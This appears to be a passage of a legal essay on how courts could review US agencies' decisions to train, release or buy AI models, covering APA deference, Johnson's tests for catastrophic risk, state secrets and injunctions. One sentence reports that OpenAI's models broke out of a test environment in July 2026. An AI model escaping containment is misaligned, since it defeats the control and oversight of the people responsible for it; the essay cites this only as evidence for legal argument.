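The strongest similarity is that in each case the agency decides whether its own project is safe enough. Johnson notes that the EPA and the FDA often act against private companies when an activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. The Energy Department started its collider even though its own experts' upper bound on the risk of killing everyone was at least ten times higher. The comparison is a little unfair because the collider figure was an upper bound, though regulators' figures are often cautious estimates too. Even so, an agency has obvious reasons to tolerate more risk from its own projects than from other people's.

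The experts may also have a stake, as the physicists on the Brookhaven panel did. AI has more independent specialists than strangelet physics did, and some are openly hostile to the leading companies. But to learn how a particular model behaves, an agency will usually have to ask the people who built it, or scientists at a laboratory whose funding depends on the programme.

Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, proposes that when nobody can calculate a reliable probability, judges should look at conflicts of interest, pressure from institutions, and safety arguments that rest on untested assumptions. These are ordinary questions about evidence, which judges can consider without understanding particle physics or neural networks. They could notice, for example, that a panel's members wanted the collider switched on, or that a department had relied on its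 AI contractor's assurance. AI projects may provide more such evidence than the colliders did, because developers keep discovering that their earlier tests and containment measures were inadequate.

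## What a court could review and order

If the plaintiff gets past every threshold obstacle, the judge asks whether the agency's decision was arbitrary and capricious. The leading case on that question is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, but dropped the requirement in 1981 because manufacturers planned to use belts that passengers could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone.

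Under the opinion, which *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) quotes, an agency loses if it relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. The judge may not substitute her own view for the agency's. *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler, 2021) explains that a judge can reverse an agency for ignoring relevant scientific evidence, but not for reaching a conclusion she dislikes.

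The second failing is probably the most useful to an opponent of an AI project. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, so an agency that later approved a similar run without considering containment would struggle to argue that containment was unimportant.

### The record of a training run

A court reviews the decision based on the material officials had at the time and the reasons they gave then. For a training run, a good record would contain the model's planned size and purpose, its data sources, a forecast of its capabilities, the security arrangements, test results from earlier models, any staff objections, and a signed approval.

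Agencies can keep such a record even though nobody fully understands how the models work. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, considers agencies that use machine learning to write rules. Engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, but they can document the training data, their design choices and the error rates in testing. The note concludes that an agency could probably satisfy a court with this information, although the public might still not understand the decision.

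The comparison with rulemaking is imperfect because of timing. An agency can test a finished model before relying on it but has only forecasts when it decides to train one, so the record for a release should contain much better evidence than the record for a training run.

If the agency kept no record, the plaintiff would probably win some relief, but perhaps not much. *Overton Park* allowed a judge to question officials who had made no findings. Since *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), which concerned a refused bank charter, courts have usually sent the decision back for a proper explanation instead. The agency's lawyers cannot supply new reasons in court. Judge Lin set aside Anthropic's designation when the only analysis behind it was a four-page memorandum. But if a court sends a decision back, the agency can write a better memorandum and approve the same training run.

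The reasons in the file may also differ from the real ones. Elliott (2021), in *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science*, recalls that when he was the EPA's general counsel, the lawyer who wrote up a decision was almost never in the room when the administrator made it. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1970s, called the written opinions in its airline route cases "a work of fiction". Courts look behind the stated reasons only after a strong showing of bad faith, as in the 2019 census case. Elliott would relax that rule when an agency asks a court to defer to its science, so the judge could find out whether the agency's own scientists had disagreed.

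### Predictions at the frontiers of science

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radiation into the environment, even though no permanent storage site existed. According to Elliott, the assumption originally rested on the testimony of one employee, who was in charge of finding a way to dispose of the waste.

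A unanimous Court upheld the assumption because the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and made a reasonable policy judgment about it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science". Elliott noted in 2021 that the storage facility had still not been built.

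A forecast of what a model will be able to do after training closely fits O'Connor's description. A decision to release the model fits it less well, because by then the agency can test whether the model helps people make a pathogen, and the result is closer to the "simple findings of fact" that O'Connor distinguished from predictions. The government would reply that it still has to predict what people will do with the model.

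The plaintiff could also dispute the agency's expertise, which Elliott complains that lower courts often don't examine. In a 2008 case, a widow sought compensation after her husband, who had worked at an Energy Department site, died of cancer. The Labor Department, relying on a computer program, found that radiation had probably not caused the cancer. The Fifth Circuit cited *Baltimore Gas* and upheld the finding, although Elliott saw no sign in the opinion that the Labor Department was expert in radiation and cancer. This argument would work better against an agency that had simply bought a model than against the Energy Department, which employs many AI researchers and weapons scientists.

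Adler argues for extra deference to agencies because they employ specialists, can respond to new findings, and make scientific judgments that are bound up with policy choices Congress assigned to them. He would withhold it only where an agency burdens a fundamental right or uses a suspect classification such as race.

Elliott thinks judges should ask harder questions about unsettled science rather than defer more. His reason is that the less scientists know, the more a decision depends on policy. He also warns that special deference tempts agencies to present policy choices as scientific ones.

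Some evidence suggests that closer review improves an agency's work. *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (Fisher, Pascual and Wagner, 2015) examines every court opinion on scientific challenges to the EPA's national air quality standards since the 1970s. Over time the EPA began to set out in advance how it would weigh evidence, and judges began to hold it to that method. The paper calls the courts a "necessary irritant" that encouraged better work. But Fisher, Pascual and Wagner deliberately chose one of the best scientific programmes in government. The EPA has a fairly stable statute for these standards and must review them every five years. An agency training its first frontier model would have no such history, and judges would have no established method to hold it to.

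### Johnson's case against deference

In a 2016 article, Johnson goes further than Elliott. He wants courts to decide whether the risk from an agency's own project is acceptable, and to do so without deferring to the agency. He would limit this review to "catastrophic and irreversible ultrahazards", in which a small trigger could release a huge force that endangers other people and no payment could make up for the harm.

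His main argument is that agencies misjudge these risks even when they act in good faith. He starts with moral hazard, in which one person gets a benefit while others bear much of the risk. On his second space shuttle flight, the astronaut Mike Mullane had a seat on the windowless lower deck, where his job in an emergency was to open the escape hatch. He stayed upstairs during re-entry to watch the glowing gas outside, until the growing force pinned him to the floor. Mullane took a small extra risk for the view, but the four other people on board shared that risk. Scientists who want to run an experiment are in a similar position, but the risk may fall on everyone on Earth.

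Agencies also want to survive. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle *Columbia* found that NASA's wish to avoid delays had compromised safety. Experts have the same biases as other people and tend to be more overconfident. Johnson doubts voters will correct these mistakes, because they rarely think about unlikely disasters and politicians expect to leave office before one happens. He adds that the Energy Department and its predecessors, while regulating themselves, buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes and injected people with plutonium without telling them.

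Johnson suggests that Congress could amend the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) or the Federal Tort Claims Act to guarantee review of catastrophic and irreversible hazards, however much discretion the agency has. But he thinks Congress is unlikely to act before a disaster, so he would rather have judges interpret the existing APA to allow stricter review.

He is more convincing about agencies than about judges. If biases are as deeply rooted as he believes, judges have them too. He answers that judges have no stake in the project, have time to study it, and hear each side attack the other's evidence. That describes an ordinary trial better than an APA case, in which the judge usually works from the agency's file and the plaintiff gets little chance to question witnesses or demand documents.

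### A test that avoids the science

Johnson's 2021 article explains how a judge might decide such a case. It uses the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to show why calculations alone are not enough. American physicists expected the bomb to explode with the force of 5 million tons of TNT, but the actual force was 15 million tons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would do almost nothing, and they could not calculate the chance that their whole model was wrong. Fallout killed a crew member of a Japanese fishing boat outside the Navy's safety perimeter.

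Johnson therefore tells judges to examine the people who assessed the risk and how they did it. He lists five factors. The table applies them to the open-model project, assuming the Department of Energy approves the release of Genesis-Science-1.

| Factor | What the judge looks for | The open-model project |
|---|---|---|
| Weak theory | New ideas that experts keep revising | Counts against the department, because nobody has a settled theory of what a model will be able to do |
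| Faulty work | Novel methods, many assumptions, poor data | Depends on the test results |
| Credulity and neglect | Pressure to play down danger, and complicated safety arguments | Mixed: the department promised open weights before the model existed, but its safety argument may be simple |
| Lack of independence | Assessors with a stake in the project | Counts against the department, because Arcee runs the tests on its own model, although government scientists design them and validate the results |
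| Fraud | Lies or invented results | No sign of any |

The department could probably still defend the release. Its simplest argument would be that the model is well behind the frontier and adds little to the open models people can already download. Johnson trusts simple arguments more because they leave less room for bias. But a model with modest general abilities might be unusually good at one branch of science if the national laboratories supplied the right data. A careful judge would ask whether anyone independent of Arcee and the department had checked for that. She should also be more demanding about a more capable successor, because the simple argument would no longer work.

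As a further check, Johnson suggests remembering that scientists value an experiment more than the public does. Particle physicists will not announce a new particle until the odds of seeing such a result by chance are below about 1 in 3.5 million, yet the Brookhaven panel at first accepted an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth.

The other check is to compare what experts say about their own work with what they say about other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall dismissed the danger from CERN's collider, but she wanted tighter financial regulation because experts can overlook unlikely disasters and have conflicts of interest. A judge could compare what the department says about the risks of Chinese open models with what it says about Genesis-Science-1.

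### Objections to Johnson's proposals

The most obvious objection is that judges are not competent to do this. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit rejected claims over radiation from nuclear weapons tests and wrote that a court would be "ill-equipped" to evaluate the officials' safety judgments. Johnson replies that judges routinely assess bias and haste in ordinary cases, and that scientists also rely on rough judgment when they choose their assumptions. This reply is convincing for conflicts of interest but less so for the first two factors, because a judge has to learn a good deal about a field to know which of its ideas are shaky.

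The test may also be too hard on AI. Johnson requires that each side be able to win sometimes. But frontier AI is always new, it changes quickly, and the people who know a model best usually work for its developer, so a judge who simply counted factors could stop every project. To avoid this, she would need to compare the project with others in the field and ask whether the agency could have been more careful.

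Critics might also worry about delay, which can end a project that depends on yearly funding. Johnson answers that his proposal covers only catastrophic and irreversible hazards, so most government work could continue undisturbed. That limit would protect AI projects less, because opponents can describe almost any powerful model as potentially catastrophic. A court would have to require real evidence of such a hazard before it applied the stricter review.

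The legal objection is the hardest to answer. Johnson concedes that the APA does not guarantee this kind of review, but argues that it does not forbid it, and that judges can revise doctrines they created. But Congress wrote the discretion exception into the statute. In *Baltimore Gas* and *State Farm*, the Supreme Court also told lower courts to defer to agencies, and in *Seven County* (2025) it demanded even more deference in environmental cases. A trial judge could not adopt the 2016 proposal without ignoring those precedents, though she could use parts of the 2021 test within ordinary review. For example, she could ask why the department had accepted the word of a contractor with a stake in the answer.

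### National security and secrecy

Two of the test decisions, the military purchase and the classified training run, concern national security. The APA has some exceptions for such matters, such as exempting military functions from its rulemaking procedures. Donohue counts hundreds of national security cases involving the APA and finds that courts have usually read its exceptions narrowly.

One of her examples is close to the classified training run. The Energy Department argued that the military exemption covered private guards at a nuclear weapons site. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 1995, because on that theory the exemption would cover even the window washers. Training a model to design warheads would be a military function much more directly, but even if the exemption applied, it would not bar a suit.

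Donohue also describes how Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the Pentagon's designation of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a military company in 2021. He was "somewhat skeptical that weighty national security interests" were at stake. In several other cases, the government removed people or companies from its lists soon after they sued.

Donohue believes courts are becoming more willing to question security claims. Her evidence is strongest for people and companies the government has singled out, such as Xiaomi. An outsider who fears a model is in a weaker position. Donohue also accepts that judges defer heavily when reviewing military purchases. Three months after her article appeared, the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, which suggests the trend is uneven.

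The government's preferred precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the refusal. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that predicting who might reveal secrets is a job for trained officials, and that courts are reluctant to intrude on the executive's national security decisions unless Congress has said otherwise.

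*Egan* was about access to secrets, so it does not establish that courts must accept every official claim about a secret project. But if the record of the training run is classified, the plaintiff's lawyers need clearances to read it, and under *Egan* a judge will rarely order the government to grant them. The judge might read the record alone. Congress expressly allows courts to consider classified information when they review terrorist designations, but no comparable statute covers AI projects. Even if the judge did read the record, no one could point out its mistakes on the plaintiff's behalf.

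The government can also withhold evidence under the state secrets privilege. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), followed the crash of a bomber that was testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it, without requiring the trial judge to read it first. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. An agency could use the privilege in the same way to hide a careless safety review.

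The government can sometimes invoke the state secrets privilege even after information has leaked. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland, although journalists and a European court had already said so. The privilege can also end a case that a court has agreed to hear. In 2018 Judge Rosemary Collyer allowed an American journalist to sue over his alleged place on a government kill list. She dismissed the case the next year after the government claimed the privilege, and the D.C. Circuit later held that he lacked standing. The plaintiff challenging the classified training run could also lose because of the privilege, even if the discretion exception did not apply.

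### Setting a decision aside or sending it back

If the agency loses, the court usually sets aside, or "vacates," its decision. The agency then has to start again if it still wants to go ahead. Sometimes the court leaves the decision in force but sends it back for a better explanation. Under *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit chooses between these remedies by considering how serious the agency's mistake was and how disruptive vacating the decision would be.

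Whether a judge sets aside the approval or leaves it in place matters most after training has started. If the agency's only error was a poor explanation, a judge might let the run continue while the agency wrote a fuller one. That would be little help to a plaintiff who fears the training itself. Setting aside the approval would not delete a model that already exists, but the judge might forbid the agency to use or share the model until it had made a new decision.

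A court could also, in principle, order an agency to delete a model. In 2021 a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. A judge would probably hesitate to order an agency to destroy an expensive model if restricting access to it would protect the plaintiff.

### Injunctions and the Navy's sonar

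A plaintiff who wants to prevent a release cannot wait for a final judgment, so she would ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the situation while the case continues. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), she must show that she is likely to win the case, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest both favour her.

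In *Winter*, lower courts had ordered the Navy to turn off its sonar during training whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the Navy's need for realistic training clearly outweighed the harm to the animals, even if the Navy had broken environmental law. Elliott thinks the Court could have handled *Baltimore Gas* similarly, by refusing to stop the reactor while allowing further study of the waste.

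Roberts also rejected the Ninth Circuit's rule that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough. This is a serious problem for anyone who fears an unlikely catastrophe. Human extinction would be irreparable, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. The plaintiff could argue, as Johnson does, that the size of the harm should make up for its low probability, but the wording of *Winter* weighs against this. As with standing, she would have a stronger case if she alleged a smaller and more probable injury, such as a break-in at her company.

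The Pentagon would rely on *Winter* to defend the military purchase, and the nuclear agency would do the same for the classified training run. Both would argue that rivals will not pause their own work during an American lawsuit. The open-model project is a better case for an injunction, because nobody can undo a release, while a delay of a few months would do the department relatively little harm.

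Setting aside the agency's decision may give the plaintiff enough relief without an injunction. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the government had not prepared an environmental impact statement before approving alfalfa genetically modified to survive a weedkiller. Nearby farmers feared that its genes would spread to their crops. The trial judge set aside the approval and also banned almost all planting. The Supreme Court held that the ban went too far, because setting aside the approval might have been enough. Under section 705 of the APA, a judge can also postpone an agency's action while considering the case.

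Either order would prevent the release of Genesis-Science-1 only if Arcee needed the department's approval to publish the weights. Otherwise, the plaintiff would need an order that also bound the company.

### How far an order can reach

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who have not sued. Several judges had used them to block President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six justices that federal courts probably lack the power to issue such injunctions. An injunction may go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

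This should make little difference to a suit over open weights. Barrett gave the example of someone who sues a neighbour for playing loud music at night. The judge can protect the plaintiff only by ordering the neighbour to turn the music down, which also benefits the rest of the street. Similarly, the department cannot publish a model to everyone except the plaintiff. The Court also left open whether the APA allows judges to set aside a policy for the whole country, and lower courts have continued to do so.

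The decision would matter more in a dispute about how an agency uses a model. If a soldier persuaded a court that a targeting model endangered her, the judge might bar the Pentagon from using it in her unit but let other units keep using it.
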